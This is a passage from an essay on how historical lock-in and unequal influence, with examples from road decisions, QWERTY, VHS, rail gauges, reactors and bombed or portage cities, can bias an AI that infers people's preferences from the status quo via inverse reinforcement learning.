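Observing a city that started with a boulevard would help the AI separate preferences from switching costs. If the log-odds of keeping a highway are d + c, where d reflects the preference for a highway over a boulevard and c reflects the cost of switching, then the log-odds of keeping a boulevard are −d + c, and half the difference between the two is d. This works only if both cities have the same preferences and switching costs. The switching costs are unlikely to be equal here, since demolishing a viaduct costs more than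 digging up a boulevard.

### Ninety residents against ten

Influence can mislead an AI even when nothing has had time to become locked in. Suppose a council is considering a new road in a district of a hundred people. Ninety of them would lose 1 unit of benefit each, from noise and fumes, and ten would gain 4 each. If everyone counts equally, the road lowers the total by 50, since 10 × 4 − 90 × 1 = −50. But if the council gives each of the ten an influence weight of w, and everyone else a weight of 1, it builds the road when

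10 × 4 × w > 90

that is, when w is above 2.25. An AI that later finds the road and assumes that everyone had equal influence will conclude that the ten gained more than 9 each, because otherwise the council would have turned the road down.

If g is what each of the ten gains, the decision depends only on g multiplied by w. The three districts below have the same road, and their councils approved it by the same margin.

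| Gain to each of the ten (g) | Influence weight of each of the ten (w) | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Total if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 120 | 90 | −50 |
| 6 | 2 | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| 12 | 1 | 120 | 90 | +30 |

Seeing more of the same council's decisions doesn't help an AI separate the ten's influence from the strength of their preferences. If the ten always have three times the influence, the AI can explain every decision equally well by assuming equal influence and tripling its estimate of everything they stand to gain or lose. It would need evidence other than the council's decisions to learn how strongly the ten want things.

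The mistake also affects an AI designed to be fair by giving everyone the same welfare weight, so that a unit of benefit counts equally whoever receives it. Suppose it considers a second road that would cost the ninety 0.8 each and again bring the ten 4 each. The true total is −32. But the AI mistook the ten's extra influence over the first decision for stronger feeling, and inferred that each of them gains at least 9 from a road like this. It therefore calculates a total of at least +18 and recommends building.

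It also doesn't help much if the council has since become fair. Suppose demolishing the first road would cost the district 60 units, while being rid of it would bring a benefit of only 50. A council that counted everyone equally would then keep the road. An AI that knew the present council was fair, but left out the cost of demolition, would mistake the road's survival for a fair judgment that the road was good for the district.

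### One equilibrium, many reward functions

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward functions of several people from how they behave together. It usually assumes that they have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward functions would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. They call these the feasible reward set. A collection of reward functions, one for each person, belongs to the set if

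Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ), for every person i, every starting state and every alternative π′ᵢ

Here πᵢ is what person i does, π₋ᵢ is what everyone else does, and Vᵢ is the total reward that person i can expect.

The set is large because the condition compares a person's options only against what the others actually do. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a train, and a city can spend its money on roads or railways. The city builds roads and the commuter drives. From this an AI learns that the commuter prefers to drive when there are roads and no railway, but not what the commuter would choose if there were a railway. The commuter may drive because the city builds roads, which it does because people drive. The economist W. Brian Arthur's model of how people adopt technologies has a similar feedback.

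Freihaut and Ramponi show that reward functions inferred from a single equilibrium can describe a different kind of game from the one people are playing. For example, a game in which players gain by doing the same thing can be mistaken for one in which they gain by doing different things. They tested this on a version of the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but each risks being let down. The inferred rewards allowed new equilibria that are not equilibria under the true rewards, because at least one player could have done better by acting differently.

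An example from Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bears more directly on power. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a crossing, each hoping the other will swerve, and both lose 10 points if they crash. Fu and colleagues gave their program an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. The program inferred that the first driver gains about a quarter of a point from swerving, whatever the other driver does. This is partly because they allowed only reward functions that ignore the other driver's action. In the true game, the first driver swerves only to avoid the crash, and would rather go straight if the other gave way. Similarly, a tenant may have stopped objecting to the highway because the council never backs down, and an AI could infer that the tenant is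 content.

Values are easier to infer from auctions. Fu and colleagues could recover what bidders were willing to pay because the rules for choosing a winner are public, and under those rules different valuations lead to different bids. There is no comparable rule for how a tenant's objection or a merchant's lunch with the mayor affects the route of a road.

Freihaut and Ramponi narrow the set by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, as Alice does. In the resulting quantal response equilibrium, an observer eventually sees what happens when people depart from their habits. In simple games, this removed the spurious new equilibria, and the inferred rewards matched the true ones better. But an observer can still infer only a person's average reward for an action, given how the others behave. To identify the reward for each combination of actions, Freihaut and Ramponi have to assume that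 it splits into one part that depends on the person's own action and another that depends on the other person's. This assumption fails for traffic, where the benefit of driving depends on how many other people are on the road.

Rare actions also make values harder to infer. In their analysis, the number of observations needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the least common action's frequency, so halving that frequency multiplies the number by sixteen. Lock-in makes some actions very rare. For example, hardly any city tears down a highway in a given year, yet those demolitions are what an AI would most need to observe.

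Economists who study competing firms have reached similar conclusions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that observed choices may not determine how firms would behave if their payoffs changed, even when the same kind of question can be answered for a single firm, because each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. The same problem arises in predicting what residents would choose on a cleared site.

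### Concern for other people

A resident may vote for a road that she will never use because her father needs it to get to work. An AI that treats the vote as evidence of her own benefit will count the father's commute twice. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two motives. In their model, the reward that a person acts on is

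Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what person i wants for themselves, the sum runs over the other n − 1 people in the group, and λᵢ is the person's level of altruism. It is zero for someone who ignores others, positive for someone who helps them, and negative for someone who would pay to see them do worse.

Here too, one group's behaviour can fit many answers. In their 2025 preprint, Villin and Dimitrakakis consider an observer who misjudges someone's altruism. If the observer doubles the estimate of how much she cares about others and halves the estimates of how strongly the others want things, her behaviour makes just as much sense as before. Influence and strength of feeling trade off in the same way in the case of the road. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose watching people in different groups. If each person appears in at least two groups, and the other members behave differently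 enough, only one level of altruism fits all the behaviour. This takes only one more person than a single group contains.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on random three-player games. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.02 when it saw four different groups and 0.35 when it saw only one, on a scale where guessing has an expected error of 1. They also simulated a kitchen where two of three slightly hostile chefs work each shift. They then replaced one chef with an AI and chose how altruistic it should be. An AI trained with their method was as helpful as they told it to be. An AI trained with a competing method, which hadn't separated the motives properly, sometimes left its partner worse off as they raised its altruism.

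Applying this to a city would mean giving up some of the assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis study games in which the players could swap places without changing how the game works, so no "structural advantage or disadvantage" comes from the dynamics. They argue that this fits many interactions, such as football and trading in markets. It doesn't fit a tenant and a highway commissioner, because the commissioner's greater influence is a structural advantage, which the model leaves out. Nor does λ capture that influence, since it measures how much a person cares about others, and a powerful official may care about the tenants a great deal or not at all.

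They also assume that everyone chooses equally consistently, which sets the scale of each person's inferred wants. Someone who picks the better option more reliably than other people will therefore seem to want it more. This does little harm when an AI studies only one person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a wrong estimate of how consistently someone chooses only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward function, which still ranks that person's options correctly. But to add up the wants of ninety residents and ten others, the AI has to know how their scales compare, because tripling one group's scale triples its influence.

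### Would a correct model remove the bias?

A defender of learning from the status quo could fairly reply that the AI in the lock-in example used the wrong model. Shah and colleagues already give their robot correct dynamics, so it would know what demolition involves. It would expect even a disliked highway to last, and wouldn't treat the highway's survival as strong evidence of anything. The second row of the lock-in table shows this effect: when the AI includes the switching cost c, the odds fall from ten trillion to 1.6. An AI that ignores switching costs is therefore misapplying the method.

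Including them takes a lot of knowledge, though. Actions themselves carry no penalty in Shah and colleagues' model, so the drawbacks of switching have to appear as bad states along the way, such as closed lanes or an empty treasury, and the feature list has to include those states. For each year, the AI would have to know how much demolition would have cost, how long it would have taken, and whether anyone had the authority to order it.

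Engineers can say that demolishing the highway would close the centre for three years, but how bad those years would be depends on how much residents mind noise and detours, which is part of what the AI is trying to infer. So even with perfect knowledge of the engineering, the AI may be unable to tell a city that likes its highway from one that keeps it only because it dreads the building work. Both would keep the highway, but only the first would build one on a cleared site.

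The AI would also need the right list of options, which Jeon and colleagues warned it may not have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines how much harm a wrong list does. In the worst case, the robot believes the person has picked the worst option available, and so infers close to the opposite of what they want. People with power often influence a choice by controlling which options are offered. Suppose officials in the 1960s offered the tenants two routes, both through their district, and the tenants picked the one that spared the school. An AI that thought "no highway" was also on offer would conclude they wanted a highway. The paper finds that some mistakes about the options do less harm than others, so a designer who isn't sure what the options were could deliberately err in the safer direction.

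How people weigh the future also affects the inference. Suppose that removing the highway would cost 8 units now and bring 1 unit a year for thirty years. Residents who discount the future at 5 per cent a year would value those benefits at about 15 units and remove the highway, while residents who discount it at 13 per cent would value them at 7.5 and keep it. An AI that saw the second group keep the highway, and wrongly assumed a rate of 5 per cent, would infer that they valued removal at no more than about half a unit a year.

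An approximately correct model may not be good enough. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard models of choice, any error in the assumed dynamics or discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds no guarantee that the two will be close when the discount rate is wrong. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a small error usually does much damage. Skalse and Abate add that an AI might avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, provided that the true one is still among them. The AI also can't count on learning how people choose from the same behaviour it uses to infer what they want, since Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that looking for the simplest overall explanation isn't enough to separate the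 two.

A correct model of the decision to build the road through the district would have to include the council. If the AI somehow knew that each of the ten had three times the influence of anyone else, it could conclude that they gained more than 3 units each, instead of more than 9. It would then no longer exaggerate their wants when planning the next road. But it still wouldn't know whether the first road was a mistake. With that much influence, the ten would have got their road whether they gained 4 units each or 12, and the district as a whole would have lost 50 units in the first case and gained 30 in the second.

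## Do markets stay locked into technologies people would not choose again?

Markets seem to be a better guide to what people value than city councils, because people can buy a typewriter without political influence and choose another model if they dislike one. If nearly everyone types on the same keyboard, an AI might reasonably conclude that people prefer it. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether that conclusion follows, and much of their debate has been about the keyboard example.

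### How an early lead becomes permanent

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the dominance of the standard QWERTY keyboard to three conditions in American offices of the 1890s. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter was worth buying only if the office could find typists who knew its layout, and those typists had reason to learn it only if offices had the machines. The second was economies of scale across the whole system, because QWERTY machines and QWERTY skills each became more valuable as the other spread. The third was quasi-irreversibility of investment, because retraining a typist who had learned another layout was expensive.

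QWERTY's lead was small at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival firms soon sold typewriters with other mechanisms and a layout that he considers more sensible. But the touch-typing method that arrived late in that decade was for QWERTY keyboards. Typists couldn't change their habits, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. An AI that saw all these firms converge on one layout might have concluded that their engineers had agreed it was the best.

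Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled this kind of competition. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B on the spot. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier buyers chose:

payoff from A = buyer's own liking for A + r × number of earlier buyers of A

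The payoff from B has the same form, and r is the benefit each earlier buyer adds. A buyer who prefers B by an amount g will still choose A once A's lead in buyers exceeds g / r. If the lead is large enough for this to be true of everyone who prefers B, all later buyers choose A and the lead can only grow.

Suppose that each new buyer favours A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that a lead of k buyers decides the market. B can still win if enough of its supporters happen to come early. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix about simulation models, gives the general formula, which mathematicians know from the problem of a gambler who plays until one side is ruined. Here it reduces to

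P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + 1.5ᵏ)

where 1.5 is 0.6 divided by 0.4.

| Lead that decides the market (k) | Chance that B wins if 60% favour A | Chance that B wins if 60% favour B | Odds, given that B won, that most people favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 8% | 92% | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 3,300 to 1 |

The last column assumes that the AI began with no opinion about which of the two technologies most people favour. The odds that most people favour B are 1.5ᵏ to 1, whether B ends up with a thousand users or a billion, because everyone who arrived after its lead reached k would have chosen B regardless of preference. Suppose that k is 3 and the first hundred buyers all chose B. An AI that treated these choices as independent would calculate odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, to 1. Only the first three choices carried any information,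 so the correct odds are about 3.4 to 1. A complete sales record would not help the AI any further, because each purchase of A before the market tips cancels one of B as evidence, which always leaves the winner with a net lead of k.

In Puffert's numerical version of the model, buyers value their favourite technology at 10 and the alternative at 8, and every ten earlier buyers of a technology add 1 to its value. A technology therefore needs a lead of about twenty buyers to win over people who prefer the other one. The bottom row of the table is reassuring about markets, because when the required lead is that large, the less popular technology almost never wins, provided that many small buyers decide for themselves. The risk is greater when compatibility matters much more than taste, which makes the required lead k small, or when one early buyer is big enough to create the whole lead.

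### Which errors could someone have avoided?

In a later variant of Arthur's model, all the buyers have the same tastes, but B improves faster than A as more people buy it. The first ten buyers of A would gain 10 each, the next ten 11, and so on. The first ten buyers of B would gain 4 each, the next ten 7, and so on. Every buyer in turn does better with A, so A takes the whole market. A hundred buyers gain 1,450 in total, but they would have gained 1,750 if they had all bought B. An observer could correctly infer from each purchase what that buyer wanted at that moment, but could not learn from all hundred purchases how good B would have become.

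Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that somebody would have had a reason to prevent this. If a firm owned B and knew those figures, it could sell B below cost to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. Buyers who anticipated the outcome might also choose B from the start. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology and that buyers responded only to earlier buyers' choices. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence to specify what they are disputing.

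In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts his hair on the left one day for no particular reason and keeps doing so for life. An AI that inferred that he dislikes parting it on the right would be wrong, but acting on the mistake would rarely hurt anyone.

In second-degree path dependence, people make a choice that is reasonable given what they know, but it later turns out worse than an alternative and is costly to undo. Liebowitz and Margolis don't call this inefficient, because nobody could have done better with the knowledge of the time. The result would still mislead an AI that took the old choice to be what people want now. The elevated highway is an example if its planners had good reason to expect it to revive the city centre.

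Only the third degree involves a remediable error, in which people knew, or could have found out, that another path was better and had a feasible way to take it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, since anyone who sees the error can profit by correcting it. They also treat the cost of organising a switch like any other cost, so they consider it efficient to keep an old standard if coordinating all its users to switch would cost more than they would gain.

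That is a sensible test of whether a government should step in, but an arrangement nobody would choose again can still pass it, so the second degree is already a serious problem for an AI designing something new. Puffert adds that the cases David and Arthur had in mind mostly involved imperfect foresight, and that the two sides have often argued about different things as a result. The three degrees also leave out who gains and loses when one standard prevails, which can matter a great deal to the losers even if the total benefit is no smaller.

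### The keyboard

David's most striking evidence that a better keyboard existed came from the United States Navy. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and the Navy reported in the 1940s that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, almost every large office in the country was missing an easy profit. But *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) points out that the Navy's study was written by Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees. Earl Strong, who had no patent at stake, compared the layouts in a 1956 study for the federal government. He tested only 20 typists, but found that those on Dvorak's keyboard were less accurate and advised against adopting it.

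Later estimates are more modest. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) lists three ergonomic studies in which typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster on Dvorak's layout. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate of about 10 per cent. So a better layout probably exists, although the gain is small. Kay observes that even a few per cent would normally be enough to win in a competitive market, so something must have kept the better layout out.

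The time it takes to retrain seems enough to explain why typists stay with QWERTY. In an invented example, a typist needs a hundred hours to become as fluent on a new layout as on the old one, and after that types 5 per cent faster. Someone who types for an hour a day would save about three minutes daily and take more than five years to recover the hundred hours. Children who have never typed would have nothing to unlearn, but they would still find QWERTY on every computer they borrowed.

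Kay's own research into the origin of QWERTY found that it was an excellent design for the earliest typewriters, which hardly anyone uses now. Their letters sat on metal bars that hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. Kay counted how often this would happen in typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Neighbouring bars are struck in succession 146 times with QWERTY, or about once in 1,000 words, and 5,599 times with the keys in alphabetical order, or once in 26 words. Galbraith and Kay give a figure of 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* finds that the French, German and Italian variants are highly efficient too.

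In 2011 Kay took these results as support for David and Arthur, because the solution had outlived the problem. Galbraith and Kay reject path dependence as the explanation. They argue that QWERTY also lets typists alternate hands efficiently, and they stress that few people replace it even though anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because in David's account typists' memory kept QWERTY in place, while the machines could be changed cheaply. David had already mentioned an Apple computer with a built-in switch to Dvorak's layout, and doubted that many owners would use it. People's reluctance to switch is good evidence that those who know QWERTY want to keep it, but much weaker evidence of what they would have chosen before they learned to type.

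### Video recorders

Liebowitz and Margolis reject the common account that VHS was a worse product than Betamax, the incompatible home video format it defeated. In their history, Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with a cassette the size of a paperback that recorded for one hour. JVC chose a larger cassette for VHS so that it could hold a whole film. When RCA began selling VHS machines in America in the summer of 1977, they recorded for four hours, compared with two for the newest Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, despite Sony's two-year start, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. In four reviews of picture quality, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference the other time.

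Buyers do seem to have wanted longer recordings, and VHS, which offered them, overcame Betamax's early lead. But VHS's eventual market share exaggerates how many buyers preferred it for that reason. Puffert summarises research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and dealers increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it and expected it to become the standard. Video rental shops later reinforced the trend by stocking more films in the more common format. By then Betamax could record for five hours, easily enough for a film or a football game. A buyer in 1984 who would have liked Betamax's smaller cassette might still have chosen VHS because of the films at the local shop. An AI that saw only the sales figures would count this buyer as someone who preferred the larger cassette.

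### Rails and wagons

George Stephenson took his railway gauge from the coal tramways, and it could easily have lost to another. Puffert notes that Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which became a model for many others, proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers who would prefer a broader gauge today don't expect the gains to repay the cost of conversion. This case closely fits the second degree, and it is unusually easy for an AI to interpret correctly because the engineers state both their preference and their reason for not converting.

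The mixture of gauges has done more harm than any single gauge. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each ended up with three regional standards. Early builders mostly expected to serve local traffic and didn't foresee how valuable it would be to join their lines. North American railways standardised fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. Spain has kept a different gauge from France, so travellers change trains at the border whether or not they ever wanted two gauges. Puffert reports an estimate that converting the Spanish gauge would cost 5 billion dollars.

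British coal wagons are a stronger candidate for harmful lock-in. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked their small size in 1915, but they stayed in use until the middle of the century. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. Van Vleck defended the small wagons on the ground that small deliveries let coal users avoid holding large stocks and save on road haulage. Scott showed that few users benefited from small deliveries, and Puffert finds his research more persuasive. An AI could easily have drawn Van Vleck's conclusion from the wagons' long survival.

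The railways couldn't capture most of that gain. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been slight until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and replacement soon followed. This was a third-degree error only if changing the law earlier would have cost less than it saved, which Scott left open. The wagons had survived partly because the law protected their owners, so an AI would have been wrong to infer from their survival that coal users preferred them.

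### Reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this design came to dominate largely because it was adopted and developed early, even though experts considered others superior. Engineers had adapted it from submarine reactors, and during the Cold War the American government was in a hurry to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Each new reactor then added to the experience of building and running the type, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

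Other accounts agree that the success of light-water reactors was not obvious in advance. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, attributes the early success of light water to military research and close ties between industry and government. In this case, most of the lead did come from one early customer, a navy choosing an engine for submarines, and the households that would later buy the electricity had no part in that choice.

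It is very hard to say how much better another reactor design would have been, because no other design has been developed as much as light water. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point about electric cars, writing that a century of investment might have made them better than petrol cars, but that a claim about what people would have learned along the way can be neither proved nor refuted. The same uncertainty means nobody can show that light water was the best choice either.

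*Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that American utility executives wanted future plants to be safer and simpler, but rejected radical departures from proven technology and strongly favoured staying with light-water reactors. That is a reasonable preference for people who have to supply electricity reliably. But light-water reactors are the proven technology because earlier buyers chose them, so an AI can't treat the executives' preference as independent confirmation that those buyers were right.

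### How common is harmful lock-in?

In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no convincing case in which a remediable error had persisted in a market. The famous examples mostly support them. Economists picked those examples because something looked wrong, so harmful lock-in should be more common among them than among technologies in general. If the best-known bad standard slows typists by a few per cent, then ordinary standards, such as screw threads or plug shapes, probably do little harm.

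There are two reasons to be less confident. First, a technology that loses early usually leaves no evidence of what it could have become, as with reactors, so the most harmful cases may be the ones nobody can demonstrate. Second, the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on works best when somebody owns the better alternative. JVC could recruit partners for VHS because it expected to profit from the format's success, whereas nobody owned the idea of a broader railway gauge. David admitted that the story of QWERTY didn't show how much of the world works this way, but he believed that many similar cases remained to be found.

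The milder kinds of lock-in are much less controversial. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves call the first two degrees commonplace, and even *Typing Errors* (1996), a Reason magazine article hostile to the whole idea, grants that the past influences the future because some things are durable.

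## How much of a city's form is a legacy of past conditions?

Cities have both features that keep old technologies in use. Their streets and sewers last for generations, and people want to live and work near other people, much as buyers in Arthur's model want what earlier buyers chose. An AI that uses a city map as evidence of what people want therefore has to ask how different the map would be if the city's past had been different. Economists have studied this question in places that suffered a disaster or lost their original purpose.

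### The shock test

Economists can't found cities at random to see which thrive. *History and Urban Economics* (Hanlon and Heblich, 2020) points out that buildings and railways also wear out so slowly that a few years of data show little. Economists instead rely on natural experiments, which are outside events that change conditions in some places but not others, roughly as an experimenter would.

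*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) uses a temporary shock to test how much a city's size depends on its history. If a city bombed much more heavily than others returns to its old growth path, something about the site probably draws people back. If it stays smaller, its earlier size was partly an accident of history. Researchers can also test whether a town shrinks after it loses the advantage that made it grow.

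In *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (2020), Lin and Rauch distinguish three things that can keep a city where it is. The first is natural advantages, such as harbours, rivers and flat land. The second is sunk investments, such as canals and railways. The third is agglomeration, the pull of other people and firms, which leads workers and employers to move near each other. The two tests only partly separate these causes.

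| What holds the city in place | If bombs destroy the city but not the site's advantages | If the site loses its original advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural advantages | It recovers | It shrinks |
| Sunk works | It recovers if enough of the works survive | It shrinks slowly, as the works wear out |
| Agglomeration | It recovers if people expect others to return | It can stay large indefinitely |

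Urban economists often use "path dependence" in a narrower sense than historians of technology do. In *Persistence and path dependence* (2022), Allen and Donaldson call the effects of a temporary event "persistence" if they fade slowly, and "path dependence" if they never fade, because the economy has moved toward a different long-run state. Either could mislead an AI trying to learn what today's residents prefer, since even an effect that eventually fades may take three centuries to do so, longer than any of those residents will live.

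Davis and Weinstein compared the population density of 39 Japanese regions in 1998 with the number of Stone Age archaeological sites in each, and found a correlation of 0.53. The same coasts and plains may have attracted people for thousands of years, or an early start may have given some regions a lasting lead. The correlation fits both explanations, so to tell them apart, Davis and Weinstein needed a case where something had suddenly changed where people lived.

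### Bombed cities that grew back

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and left 40 per cent of their people homeless. It spared other cities for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. American planners left Kyoto alone because of its historical significance, and Sapporo was largely out of range. American bombers dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki because clouds hid their primary target.

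Davis and Weinstein studied 303 cities, most of them almost untouched, and estimated

growth from 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other factors

where ρ (rho) is the share of the wartime change that still remained in 1960. If the damage was permanent, ρ is 1 and wartime losses don't affect later growth. If the cities recovered fully, ρ is 0 and every percentage point lost in the war comes back. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict.

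Their estimate of ρ − 1 was −1.05, so the typical bombed city had regained its relative size within fifteen years. After allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, they found that cities had recovered about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government rebuilding money explains little of this recovery, since it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the most heavily damaged cities, which grew by 55 to 96 per cent.

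Most people who left these cities were refugees, and they may have returned only because they had no other home. Davis and Weinstein reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth paths, although the bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5 per cent in Nagasaki. This partly answers the objection, but most residents survived even in those two cities. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while East German cities followed a different pattern. Under some political systems, then, a good site may not be enough to bring a city back.

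Hiroshima also shows that recovery needn't be due to natural advantages. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, examined the city block by block. The bomb flattened almost everything within two kilometres of the centre, while much of the outskirts survived. The centre became the emptiest part of the city, but within five years it was the main hub again. Altitude, access to water and other features they could measure didn't explain its return. Their model of the city predicted the recovery only when it included agglomeration, and it then also had a second equilibrium in which the centre never came back.

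Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that people returned partly because they expected others to. Recovery plans, surviving property rights, the tram network and even the memory of the ruined castle may have led people to expect the centre to be in the same place. They may only have wanted to be where everyone else was going, and the old centre was the easiest place to agree on. An AI that saw the centre rebuilt might infer instead that people valued that particular ground.

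### Towns that outlived their purpose

The second version of the test suits a string of towns in the eastern United States on the fall line, where rivers cross the last rapids before the coastal plain. Boats couldn't pass the rapids, so people had to unload cargo and carry it overland, which is called portage. Richmond, for example, grew up at the falls of the James River, where tobacco growers from the interior met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways later made portage unnecessary, and by 1890 almost none of these rivers carried commercial traffic.

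Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, compared areas within 15 miles of a place where a river crosses the fall line with other areas in the same river basin. They controlled separately for being near a river and being near the fall line. They included every crossing, not just those with a recorded trading post, because a list of known trading posts would favour the towns that survived.

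In 2000, counties near a point where a river crosses the fall line were about 2.5 times as dense as comparable counties (a difference of 0.91 in log population density). Towns also tend to be larger where the river drains more land upstream, since more farmers once sent their crops down it. A 10 per cent larger upstream area goes with about 4 per cent greater density today. Augusta, on the Savannah River, is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which was briefly the state capital but stands on a river with a much smaller basin. The Mississippi crosses the fall line without forming rapids, and no city stands there.

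Bleakley and Lin's history rules out a preference for living beside rapids as the main reason for this pattern, although an AI that compared the map with the terrain might infer such a preference. Old buildings and infrastructure could still explain why the towns survived. But they found that only a small share of today's homes date from before portage became obsolete, and that share is even smaller in the portage towns than elsewhere. Transport infrastructure didn't explain the towns' survival either. Bleakley and Lin can't exclude some other large asset, but agglomeration is the likelier explanation. A woman who says she wants to live in Richmond is right about her own preferences, but if the city had grown up forty miles away, she would probably want to live there instead.

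Differences in the land may explain the contrast with Japan. Bleakley and Lin note that natural conditions vary much more across Japan than across the American Midwest and coastal South. Cities return to the same sites when only a few are good, but when many would do, an early accident or a shared expectation can determine where a city grows. Lin and Rauch give the example of Chicago, which was one of several sites on Lake Michigan with a similar portage. St. Louis stood near the meeting of two great rivers and had been a major trading centre for decades before Chicago became a town. But people expected Chicago to become important, invested in its canal and railways, and by 1880 had made it the largest city in the region.

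### When the old location is a bad one

If many sites are about equally good, it does little harm when accident determines which one is used. For example, Lin and Rauch describe research by Redding, Sturm and Wolf, who found that Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country's division and stayed there after reunification. The large sunk cost of creating a hub outweighed any difference between the two locations. An AI shouldn't infer from Frankfurt's traffic that it is the better place for a hub, though no one has shown that it is worse.

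Roman towns are a more troubling case. In a draft of *Resetting the Urban Network*, Michaels and Rauch (2014) compared Britain with France, since the Romans had built similar towns in both. After Roman rule collapsed in Britain in the early fifth century, the towns there emptied and didn't function again until about 600, while many French towns survived. They divided the land into one-kilometre squares and measured how much more likely squares near Roman sites were to contain a later town than squares elsewhere. Until about 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today 16 of the 20 largest French cities are near the site of a Roman town, compared with 3 of the 20 largest in Britain.

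The difference mattered because transport had changed. Roman towns depended on roads, which the army used in all weathers. In the Middle Ages the roads decayed and boats improved, so a town gained more from being on the coast or a navigable river. British towns, which had to start again, were about two and a half times as likely to have access to water transport as their Roman predecessors. French towns' access hardly improved. A merchant who left an inland French town for an empty riverbank would have had better transport but nobody to trade with.

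Within both France and Britain, towns with access to the sea in 1200 grew almost 10 per cent faster per century over the next six hundred years than towns without it. In a draft of *Resetting the urban network*, Michaels and Rauch calculate that if all the larger French towns had had such access, their combined population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 per cent higher. The abstract of the published version (2017) is more cautious, saying that towns without access "missed out on growth opportunities".

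In 1700, the French were digging canals at great expense, and those they began between 1200 and 1800 now run for more than 1,880 kilometres. An AI studying France at the time could have used this evidence to avoid wrongly inferring from the location of the towns that water transport mattered little to people. The canals are better evidence of what people wanted then, because somebody had to decide to dig them, whereas the towns had stayed where the Romans put them.

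### What owners build on cleared ground

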